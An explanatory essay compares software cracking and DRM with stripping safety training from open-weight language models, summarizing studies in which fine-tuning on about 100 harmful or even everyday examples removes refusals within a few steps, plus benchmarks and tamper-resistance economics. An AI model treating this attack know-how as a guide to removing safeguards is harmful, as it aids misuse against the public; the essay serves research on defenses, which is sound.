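# Gradient descent as an attacker that needs no understanding of the safeguard

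## Software locks and model safeguards when the attacker owns the copy

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight AI model. The download contains the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. Before release, developers usually train safeguards into the weights so that the model declines harmful requests or lacks certain dangerous knowledge. Some people who download the model train it further to remove these safeguards. Software vendors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, as some buyers remove the copy protection from games and media players. Cracking a protected program usually requires finding out how the protection works, but retraining a model doesn't require understanding its safeguards. The attacker supplies examples of the behavior they want, and gradient descent, a general-purpose training procedure, finds the changes to the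 weights.

### The man-at-the-end setting

Whether the target is a software lock or a model's safeguards, the attacker holds a complete working copy on their own machine. Security researchers call this the man-at-the-end setting, as opposed to the man in the middle, from whom cryptography protects messages in transit. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) lists the tools such an attacker can use, including debuggers that halt a program at any point, disassemblers that turn machine code into readable instructions, emulators, and even a custom operating system. The attacker can observe everything that happens inside the program, whereas an attacker on a network starts with little, perhaps a web page through which to send requests. The man at the end can also switch off the operating system's security features (Basile, De Sutter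 and colleagues, 2023, *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*), so a vendor can rely only on protections inside the program or on a server that the vendor still runs.

According to De Sutter and colleagues, an attacker who owns the copy will always defeat any practical protection given enough time and resources, and the defender's goal is to make the attack cost more than it returns. How much protection is enough varies a good deal. In examples from Basile and colleagues, a master key must never leak, the key to a live event must stay secret for five minutes, and a vendor worried about unlicensed copies may be content if running them undetected costs more than buying licenses.

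Developers of open-weight models are in the same position, but with fewer ways to correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version because the model ran on computers under its control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. When the paper was written, users were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and nobody can recall those copies.

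### License checks, DRM and obfuscation

A license check is code that tests whether the user has a right to run the program, for instance by looking for a valid key, and stops the program if not. Digital rights management (DRM) combines software protection with encryption to restrict copying and use. A film, for example, arrives scrambled, and the player unscrambles it with a key while showing it. Since the check and the key have to be on the user's machine at some point, vendors add obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is harder to understand. One common method, control flow flattening, splits the program into blocks and routes them all through a central dispatcher, which hides their natural order. Another inserts opaque predicates, conditions that always give the same result but don't appear to, in front of code that never runs, so the attacker has to read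 the dead code along with the live code. Obfuscation only delays attackers. Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical assessment of the code comprehension effort needed to attack programs*, note that theorists proved perfect obfuscation impossible in 2001.

Even ordinary compilation offers a little protection. Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026) count it as a form of protection in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, because many vendors ship machine code instead of source code to keep others from learning how their software works. The defender is not always the honest party, since malware authors use the same techniques against the analysts who take their programs apart.

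### How training puts a safeguard into the weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its weights number in the billions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 550 billion tokens of text, and by current standards those are small models. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from a measure of error, the loss, which for a language model is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss holds one slope for every weight, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight against its slope:

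new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Suppose a toy model has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 5 the loss is 4 and the slope is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. The next update brings the weight to 4.28, and further updates bring it arbitrarily close to 3, without the procedure being given 3 as the answer. With a badly chosen learning rate, such as 1, the weight jumps from 5 to 1, then back to 5, and never settles. Each update is one step, and researchers commonly report an attacker's effort as a number of steps. The update formula uses the error and the slopes, but no information about what any weight is for.

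Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a finished model, with far fewer examples. The longest fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text in the original training. Whoever chooses the examples determines the direction in which the weights move, whether that is the developer's safety team or a stranger who downloads the model.

Refusal training is fine-tuning of this sort, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests it could otherwise answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) call it the primary technical safeguard against malicious use in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It changes how the model responds but doesn't necessarily remove what the model knows, so a user who gets past the refusal may find the knowledge intact.

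Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. The method that Li and colleagues propose, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Its loss has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

To find a direction for the forget loss, Li and colleagues compare the original model's activations when a prompt casts it as a novice in a hazardous subject with its activations when a prompt casts it as an expert. The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text toward the novice's side. The retain loss penalizes any change in the activations on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, and the number α sets how much that penalty counts. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce the two losses together. Li and colleagues intended the method mainly for closed models, where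 the provider keeps the weights and users only send in text. A developer can also leave the hazardous text out of the original training, so that there is less to unlearn.

Companies that serve a model from their own computers add filters, separate programs that scan incoming requests and outgoing answers. Filters do not help once the weights are public, because the user decides which programs to run and can leave out any filter the developer ships with the model. Casper and colleagues describe such filters as trivial to disable and exclude them from their survey of safeguards for open-weight models. Some arrangements keep some of the model's layers on the developer's server, much like the online checks of commercial software, but a model that users cannot run in full on their own is not open-weight in the usual sense. The remaining option is to build safeguards into the weights, but Casper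 and colleagues report that those made by fine-tuning and unlearning have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

### Keeping a secret and preventing a change

Software protection serves two purposes that are easily confused. Confidentiality means keeping something secret, such as a key or a valuable algorithm. Integrity means preventing changes to released software, so that a game's rules or a program's login check keep working as the vendor wrote them.

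An encrypted film depends on confidentiality. Anyone who copies the key out of the player's memory can decrypt the film, even if the player itself is unmodified. A game's license check depends on integrity, because an attacker can defeat it without learning any secret, by changing the game so that the check has no effect. A model's refusals also depend on integrity. The weights are public, so there is no key to steal, and the refusals last only as long as the weights that produce them stay roughly as the developer left them.

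Unlearning is harder to classify. It aims to deny the user some piece of knowledge, which looks like confidentiality, and if the knowledge is actually gone, there is nothing left to guard. But if the knowledge is still in the weights and the model just doesn't output it, the safeguard depends on nobody altering the weights, as refusals do.

Commercial programs often rely on confidentiality to help protect integrity. Regano and colleagues describe the usual combination of obfuscation, which makes the code harder to understand, and anti-tampering code, which reacts to changes in the program and makes it harder to patch. A cracker who cannot find the license check will have trouble removing it. A model's weights are also hard to read, for the developer as well as the attacker, but this may not hinder an attacker who never tries to read them.

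### Measuring what an attack recovers

An experiment on removing safeguards has to test whether the harmful ability or behavior came back and whether the model still works. The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues had specialists write 4,157 questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a set of 3,668. The questions cover precursors, neighboring topics and components of dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, and experts removed whatever they judged sensitive.

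A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not necessarily make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A model can also score above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made a subset of 868 questions, removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a second version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. A rise from 25% to 40% on the original biology set could come from better test-taking alone, without any recovered knowledge of biology.

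StrongREJECT measures something else, namely how fully a model answers harmful requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 requests that the major providers forbid, and had a language model grade each response:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the grader rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with nothing useful in it. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Many earlier graders overstated the success of attacks by counting anything short of a refusal. One published attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the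 answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, their grader differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.58 for a simple search for refusal phrases. The requests are deliberately modest enough that anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so a high score shows that a model is willing and coherent but is little evidence of rare expertise.

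Researchers mostly measure general ability with tests unrelated to harm. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields that require more reasoning and have up to ten options each. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

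Li and colleagues' results on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, show why a safeguard needs to be tested both for the knowledge it removes and for the knowledge it leaves intact. The unlearning method CUT lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, near chance, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU, an older method, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% but lowered the MMLU score to 45.2%. CUT did sharply lower the scores on two MMLU subjects close to its targets, virology and computer security, which the small drop in the average doesn't show.

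MMLU no longer separates the best models from one another. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated level of human experts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the ceiling of the trend at about 94%. This matters less for experiments on safeguards, because they compare a model with an altered copy of itself, and a drop from 90% to 60% is as clear on an easy test as on a hard one.

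## The view that fine-tuning removes safeguards without understanding them

Blind removal means removing a safeguard from a model without having worked out how the safeguard operates. The case for thinking it possible rests on how training works:

1. The fine-tuner, the person who trains the released model further, can score its outputs by computing the loss for any prompt and wanted answer.
2. The gradient turns this score into a direction for every weight.
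3. Nothing in the update refers to the safeguard.
4. Therefore the fine-tuner need not know where in the weights the safeguard lies or how it works.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the loss for this kind of training as a sum over the examples:

loss = sum of −log p(wanted answer | prompt)

Here p is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives the wanted answer to the prompt. The formula contains only prompts, answers and weights, so the formula and the fine-tuner's work are the same whether the developer's safety training changed one layer of the network or all of them.

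A software cracker can test a change to a program by checking whether it runs without a valid key. But nearly every wrong change gives the same result, so the result doesn't show which change to try next, and the cracker usually has to study the program to find out. By contrast, a model's loss shifts slightly with each small change in a weight, even while the model still refuses, so the fine-tuner can tell that a change helped long before the refusals stop.

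All three premises of the argument could be true and fine-tuning could still fail. Gradient descent might stall before the refusals disappear, or it might damage the model so badly that nobody would want to use it. Only experiments can show how often fine-tuning works and how much it damages the model.

Nobody seems to have explicitly published the contrast with software cracking, although several writers come close. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws six analogies between AI safety and computer security, none of them with cracking or DRM. The closest compares safety fine-tuning with internet routing, because in both cases engineers added security to a system that others had designed without it. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, cites the failure to control copied music and films as a reason to doubt that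 companies can keep their weights secret, but this issue doesn't arise for weights that the developer has published.

A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* (2026), likens a tamper-resistant model to a clock whose gears must never let it show a certain number, even if someone with a full toolkit tampers with it. A clock is protected partly because the clockmaker knows more than the person tampering with it, and the post argues that AI developers may be losing this advantage. Gade, who worked on removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, recalled in a forum comment being fairly sure beforehand that it would work to some degree "because gradient descent is quite good".

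### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight, z, is enough to show how the gradient works against a trained-in preference. Suppose the model answers a question with either A or B, and gives B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Earlier training has left z at −4, so the model gives B about 2% of the time. The fine-tuner wants B, uses the loss −log p and sets the learning rate to 1. The slope of this loss is −(1 − p), and since gradient descent moves against the slope, each step adds 1 − p to the weight:

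new z = z + (1 − p)

| Step | z | Probability of B | Next push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −3.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −2.06 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 3 | −1.18 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 4 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

After five training steps, the model gives B more often than A, and the fine-tuner has not had to ask why it avoided B before. The updates are largest at the start, when B is least likely, and shrink as B becomes more common.

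Training the model harder against B therefore adds little protection. If the developer had pushed z down to −8, the model would give B only about once in 3,000 answers, less than a fiftieth as often as at −4. But B would pass 50% on the ninth step instead of the fifth.

In a network with billions of weights, z is no longer a weight itself. It is a score that the network computes from all of its weights, and the slope for any one weight w has two factors:

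slope for w = −(1 − p) × (change in z per unit change in w)

Standard training software computes this product for every weight in one backward pass through the network. The second factor is always 1 in the toy model, but in a real network it differs from weight to weight. If it were close to zero for every weight, training would stall no matter how large the push was. A defender might try to cause this, but making the model refuse more firmly changes only p, which leaves the push at full strength.

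### The few-step results of 2023

In October 2023, two groups reported that very little fine-tuning was enough to remove refusals. The models they used are now much less capable than the best open ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest chat version of Llama 2 on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other requests, in 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses received the worst grade. The share rose to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, and to 91.8% with 100 examples. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. The ten-example run on Llama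 2 took five steps, the same number as in the toy model above.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an unusually good test of the argument because its weights are not public. Qi and colleagues uploaded their examples to OpenAI, which trained the model on its own computers and gave them access to the result. The only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the examples. They never saw the weights, before or after training, so they could not have inspected the safeguard.

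In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organizations, using 100 examples and about one hour on a single graphics processor. The models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions before fine-tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The developers who disclosed their safety training had used between 70,000 and 200,000 examples.

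The 200 questions came from categories that the fine-tuning examples did not cover, so the models had not just learned to answer particular kinds of request. The examples were also all in English, but after fine-tuning, the larger of the two Llama 2 models gave violating answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from less than 20% in both. Training changed whatever the refusals had in common across subjects and languages, even though no one had identified what that was.

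The work on StrongREJECT showed that an attack achieves little if it stops a model's refusals but leaves the model incoherent. Here the models stayed usable after fine-tuning. The larger Llama 2 model scored 54.6% on MMLU before and 54.5% after, and its average over six tests of general ability fell from 55.8 to 55.1. Some of the other models improved slightly. Two human raters judged 76% of the larger Llama 2 model's answers extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful, so most of its answers contained harmful content and did not merely lack a refusal.

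### Losing a safeguard by accident

The fine-tuning in these experiments was meant to remove the refusals, but Qi and colleagues also ran a series in which it was not. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on each of two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which many people use to make models better at following instructions. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on a third collection, which contained questions about images. For Llama 2 they used the officially recommended settings, as a conscientious user would.

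Harmful answers became more common every time. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger increase in two later models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, after training on only 100 examples from the same two collections of instructions.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instructions, collection 1 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
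| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instructions, collection 2 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 | Instructions, collection 1 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 | Instructions, collection 2 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 | Questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 100 examples, collection 1 | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 100 examples, collection 2 | 6.2% | 66.9% |
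| Guo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 100 examples, collection 1 | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 100 examples, collection 2 | 7.3% | 73.6% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the models, graders and training settings differ. Within the earlier study, though, accidental damage was clearly smaller than deliberate damage. Llama 2 reached at most 16.1% after training on instructions, compared with about 80% after training on 50 harmful examples.

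These results support the argument in a way that the deliberate attacks cannot, because the safeguard weakens even though the person doing the training neither understands it nor intends to weaken it. The loss in these runs measures how well the model rewrites a sentence or answers a question about a photograph, and it involves no harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else (catastrophic forgetting), or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training the model in one weakens the other. Either would be easier to understand given that ordinary fine-tuning has no counterpart to the retain loss used in unlearning, so nothing pulls the weights back when they drift away from refusing.

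After harmless fine-tuning, it was also consistently easier to get answers to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to requests in other categories. Qi and colleagues think the developers' safety examples may have covered these areas less well, or that the original training text may have been unbalanced, but they did not test either idea.

More safety training beforehand did little to prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra training on refusals, with 256 examples in one version and about 10,000 in another, after which neither version gave any harmful answers. After fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples, the first gave harmful answers to 85.7% of the requests and the second to 59.6%. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 72.4% and 67.5%. This is roughly what one would expect from the toy model, where removing a much stronger preference takes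 only a few more steps.

Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, which seems to understate it for Llama 3.1, whose MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The description fits Qwen 2.5 better, as its score fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. In both models, refusals declined more than knowledge did.

Not every kind of harmless fine-tuning has this effect. Many users train with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After LoRA training on 100 everyday examples, the previously untouched Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time, less often than before the training, and Qwen 2.5 did so 4.5% of the time. After 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8% for Llama 3.1 but only 9.1% for Qwen 2.5. A model given a small adjustment with LoRA may well still refuse harmful requests.

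In the same study, Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer to see whether they favored words that begin a refusal or words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned Llama 3.1, the signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher. They then copied the final layer's activations from the intact model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of refusal's original margin over compliance. They conclude that the model still detects that a request is harmful, but that fine-tuning has disturbed the last stage, where this detection leads to a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) similarly finds that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's perception of harm unimpaired but makes it more compliant overall.

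This account required several kinds of measurement. A software cracker would want this kind of knowledge before modifying a program, but the fine-tuning that caused the change did not use it.

If a fine-tuned model can still detect harm, its refusals should be easy to restore, and they were. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 everyday examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Qi and colleagues had less success mixing safety examples into the harmless data from the start. With 250 to 1,000 safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to around 20% of requests, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Such repairs help a business that wants its customized chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but they don't stop a fine-tuner who wants a model without refusals.

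A company that fine-tunes models for customers can screen the data they upload, but a list of cooking questions contains nothing to flag. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the general point that harmless examples pass the tools that detect toxic text. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that turns a model into a tutor, trusts the developer's safeguards and doesn't notice that some of them are gone.

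Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards other than refusals. *Fine-tuning LLMs to expand on summaries unearths pretraining texts* reports on three models that normally paraphrase the books in their training data. After they were fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full passages, all three reproduced stretches of up to 440 words exactly. Training them on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect as training on other books, but training on artificially generated text had almost none. So the content of the examples matters, even when nobody chose it with the safeguard in mind.

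### The position in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tried to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning. One defense, tamper-resistant fine-tuning, is designed for this purpose. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people could undo the current methods with "just dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes".

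Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that defenses added after the original training withstand at most a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred for the best. Casper and colleagues put the limit somewhat higher, at several hundred steps, when people other than the inventors test the defenses. The inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap suggests that a defense that withstands its designers' attacks may not withstand other people's. More recently, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reported that researchers managed to tamper with all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested.

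Removing safeguards is also common outside research. Casper counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that users had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The count relies on how uploaders label their models, so it is weak evidence of how well each model works or how many people use it. Still, it suggests that many hobbyists can remove safeguards, and most of them have probably never studied how refusals work inside a network.

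Developers have been slow to test, before release, whether hostile fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the leading open-weight models, they knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of such a test.

### Whether choosing examples and settings is itself understanding

A skeptic could reply that fine-tuning does involve understanding, which the fine-tuner applies in choosing the examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. These choices affect the result. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which the content of the data made a large difference to how well an attack worked, and they note that a defense can survive one set of choices and fail against another. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless data, departing from the recommended settings generally made the loss of safety worse.

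The choices made in fine-tuning require knowledge of the goal and of ordinary training. A person has to know what a willing answer looks like to write an example of one, and has to know which learning rates usually work for models of that size, which developers publish for honest users. A person could know all of this without knowing whether refusals depend on the first layer or the last. A software cracker, by contrast, has to find the license check, and knowing how to use a debugger only helps with the search.

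The experiments support this view reasonably well. Yang and colleagues used the same method, with 100 examples each time, on eight models whose developers had trained them for safety with different methods and amounts of data. It worked on all eight, though it should have failed on some if success had depended on fitting the attack to the particular safeguard. OpenAI controlled nearly all of the fine-tuning settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which left attackers little room to adjust the method to that model.

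Guo and colleagues found that 100 everyday examples can remove most of a model's refusals, even when the examples are selected to do the least damage. Earlier researchers had proposed that harmless data damages refusals because of a few unusual examples that happen to pull the weights against the safety training. If so, a person would have to find those examples or include them by chance. But after Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Llama 3.1 on 100 everyday examples picked at random, it gave harmful answers to 76.2% of requests. When they used two published methods to select the 100 examples that pulled least against the safety training, the rates were 52.7% and 66.7%, about 24 and 10 percentage points lower.

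Ranking examples by their effect on the weights is a step toward studying the safeguard, since it uses measurements of the model. This might help an attacker, but the results with random examples show that it isn't necessary against a model with ordinary refusal training.

General skill in machine learning is still a barrier for some people. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early proposal for models that resist harmful adaptation, aimed to increase the compute, data and talent an attacker needs, and did not include knowledge of the safeguard among those requirements. The talent may become less scarce, however. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the engineering expertise needed for fine-tuning a "fragile barrier" because AI companies are building agents meant to automate AI research. A person with such an agent could let it choose the fine-tuning settings.

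Data may be harder to get, depending on what the safeguard does. A model that refuses already has the knowledge, so the examples only have to show it answering. If the developer has kept some knowledge out of the model, the fine-tuner has to find that knowledge and supply it in the examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be in practice. In either case, the fine-tuner needs to know about the subject, or where to find texts on it, but does not need to understand the model's internals.

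The skeptic's point is stronger when a defense makes ordinary fine-tuning fail. The fine-tuner can then try other settings and keep whichever scores best. This takes more computing time but no insight into the defense, so it still counts as blind removal. Alternatively, the fine-tuner can diagnose why the training fails and change the attack accordingly. An attacker who has to do this is doing much the same work as a cracker.

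## The view that software protection gives grounds for optimism

Software vendors keep paying for protection even though they expect attackers to break it eventually. Their experience suggests that a safeguard on an open-weight model can be worth building even if a determined attacker could remove it. Nobody seems to have made the full argument for AI models, but parts of it exist. Researchers in software protection hold that a defense succeeds if it makes attacks unprofitable. An economist has estimated what delaying an attack by a few weeks is worth to game publishers, and a group of AI researchers has compared limited claims about safeguards to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. None of them endorses the combined argument, and the AI researchers are pessimistic about the safeguards they tested.

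### Making an attack uneconomic

Perfect protection was never available to the software industry. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) give the full version of a proof they first published in 2001. They set a strict standard for obfuscation, the virtual black box, which requires that the obfuscated code reveal nothing that one couldn't also learn by running the program and looking at its outputs.

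The core of the proof uses two programs. Program C outputs a secret value for one secret input and 0 for every other input. Program D takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns C's secret input into C's secret value, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run C will practically never guess the secret input, so C looks like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who holds a working copy of C, however scrambled, can feed the copy to D and get a 1, which proves that C doesn't always output 0. Barak and colleagues build on this idea to construct programs whose source code anyone can recover from any working version, though not from the outputs alone. No obfuscator can protect these programs, so no obfuscator can protect every program.

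Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived and point out that weaker kinds of obfuscation could still help protect software. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) describes a 2013 candidate for one such kind, which guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that do the same thing. The candidate was far from practical. In the only implementation Barak knew of, a circuit of 16 elementary logic gates grew to 31 gigabytes. Vendors therefore kept using methods with no proof of security.

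The theorem is about confidentiality, or what an attacker can learn from a program. A model's refusals depend on integrity, so the theorem neither rules out safeguards that resist fine-tuning nor gives any reason to expect them. It is relevant to the optimist as history, because the software protection industry carried on after theorists had shown that perfect protection was impossible.

The industry could carry on because it judged protection by an economic standard. Collberg, Thomborson and Low, in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, wanted reverse engineering to become impossible or at least "economically inviable". Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, in *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, similarly call a protection effective if the difficulty of an attack outweighs the expected reward. As a formula:

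expected profit = chance of success × value of success − cost of the attack

If a crack is worth $50,000 and has a 50% chance of success, a rational attacker will not spend more than $25,000 on it. A defender can raise the cost, lower the chance of success, or reduce the value of the result. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) also counts a protection as successful if attackers give up partway or expect to earn more by attacking another company's product.

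This standard tolerates a lot of failure. Abrath and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 37% of installed software worldwide was unlicensed, at an estimated loss of $46.3 billion. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of credit cards, whose magnetic stripes were fundamentally insecure. The card networks still kept fraud below 0.1% by managing the risk.

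A model safeguard meets this standard if removing it takes more effort than the attacker's other ways of getting the same capability, such as training a model without the safeguard. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), research on tamper resistance aims to bring the effort of removal closer to that of full retraining. A safeguard that achieved this would hardly need to be stronger. Ordinary refusal training falls far short, since results from 2023 showed that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove it.

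More fundamentally, the economic standard assumes an attacker who wants to make money. Abrath and colleagues say that their protections target economically driven attackers. That includes people who would use an unlocked model for fraud, but someone who wants to kill many people may not mind spending more than they get back. Their budget is still limited, so a safeguard could stop them if removing it were unaffordable, but that is harder to achieve than making removal unprofitable.

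### What a few weeks' delay is worth

An attack may succeed too late to matter. Abrath and colleagues count a protection as successful if it holds until the provider has made a healthy profit. The best evidence that delay is profitable comes from Denuvo, a DRM system for PC games. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the online game store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

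Volckmann found nothing that explained why some games were cracked sooner than others. heise's *Games* mentions price and user ratings among the characteristics that made no difference, and TechSpot adds popularity and genre. Volckmann could therefore treat the date of a crack as more or less random, and compare the revenue of games after a crack with that of similar games that were still uncracked. If crackers had gone for the most popular games first, for instance, this comparison would have mixed up the effect of the crack with that of popularity.

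The loss depended heavily on how soon the game was cracked. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss is about 5% if the crack takes six weeks, and close to zero if it takes twelve.

These figures are estimates because Volckmann did not have the publishers' sales records and used player counts and Steam reviews as stand-ins, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Press accounts also differ on the overall average loss, with heise giving a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, and Slashdot an average of 19%. They agree on the decline over time, which matters more here. After three months Denuvo protects so little revenue that Volckmann sees little reason to keep it, and TechSpot notes that large publishers such as Ubisoft and EA remove it some months after release.

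For a model, the equivalent of launch revenue would be a temporary lead for defenders. If a safeguard held for three months, software companies could use the time to fix flaws that the unlocked model might help attackers exploit, and companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening of suspicious requests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend such preparations alongside better safeguards and consider it far too early to dismiss tamper resistance.

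Three months of protection is enough for a game because most of its sales come early, but hazardous knowledge doesn't lose its value on the same schedule. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix, which may take weeks or months, while instructions for making a toxin are just as useful years later. A safeguard on those instructions might have to hold until society had built a defense against the toxin. People could undo the safeguards of 2025 in minutes, far less time than either kind of knowledge would require.

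An optimist can answer that a safeguard only has to last as long as the model matters. New models replace old ones quickly, and hardly anyone today would bother to unlock a model from 2023. This argument is strongest where attackers and defenders compete, as in computer security. If defenders use a newer model to find and fix the flaws that an older one can exploit, the older one becomes less dangerous even after someone unlocks it.

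The argument is weaker where a fixed amount of help is enough. If an old model could guide a novice through making a particular poison, it could still do so after a better model was released. Attackers might prefer the better model, but then the danger would come from a more capable system. So a later model makes an old one less important mainly when the later model strengthens the defense, or when the old one was never capable enough to do serious harm.

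### Repairing protection after a break

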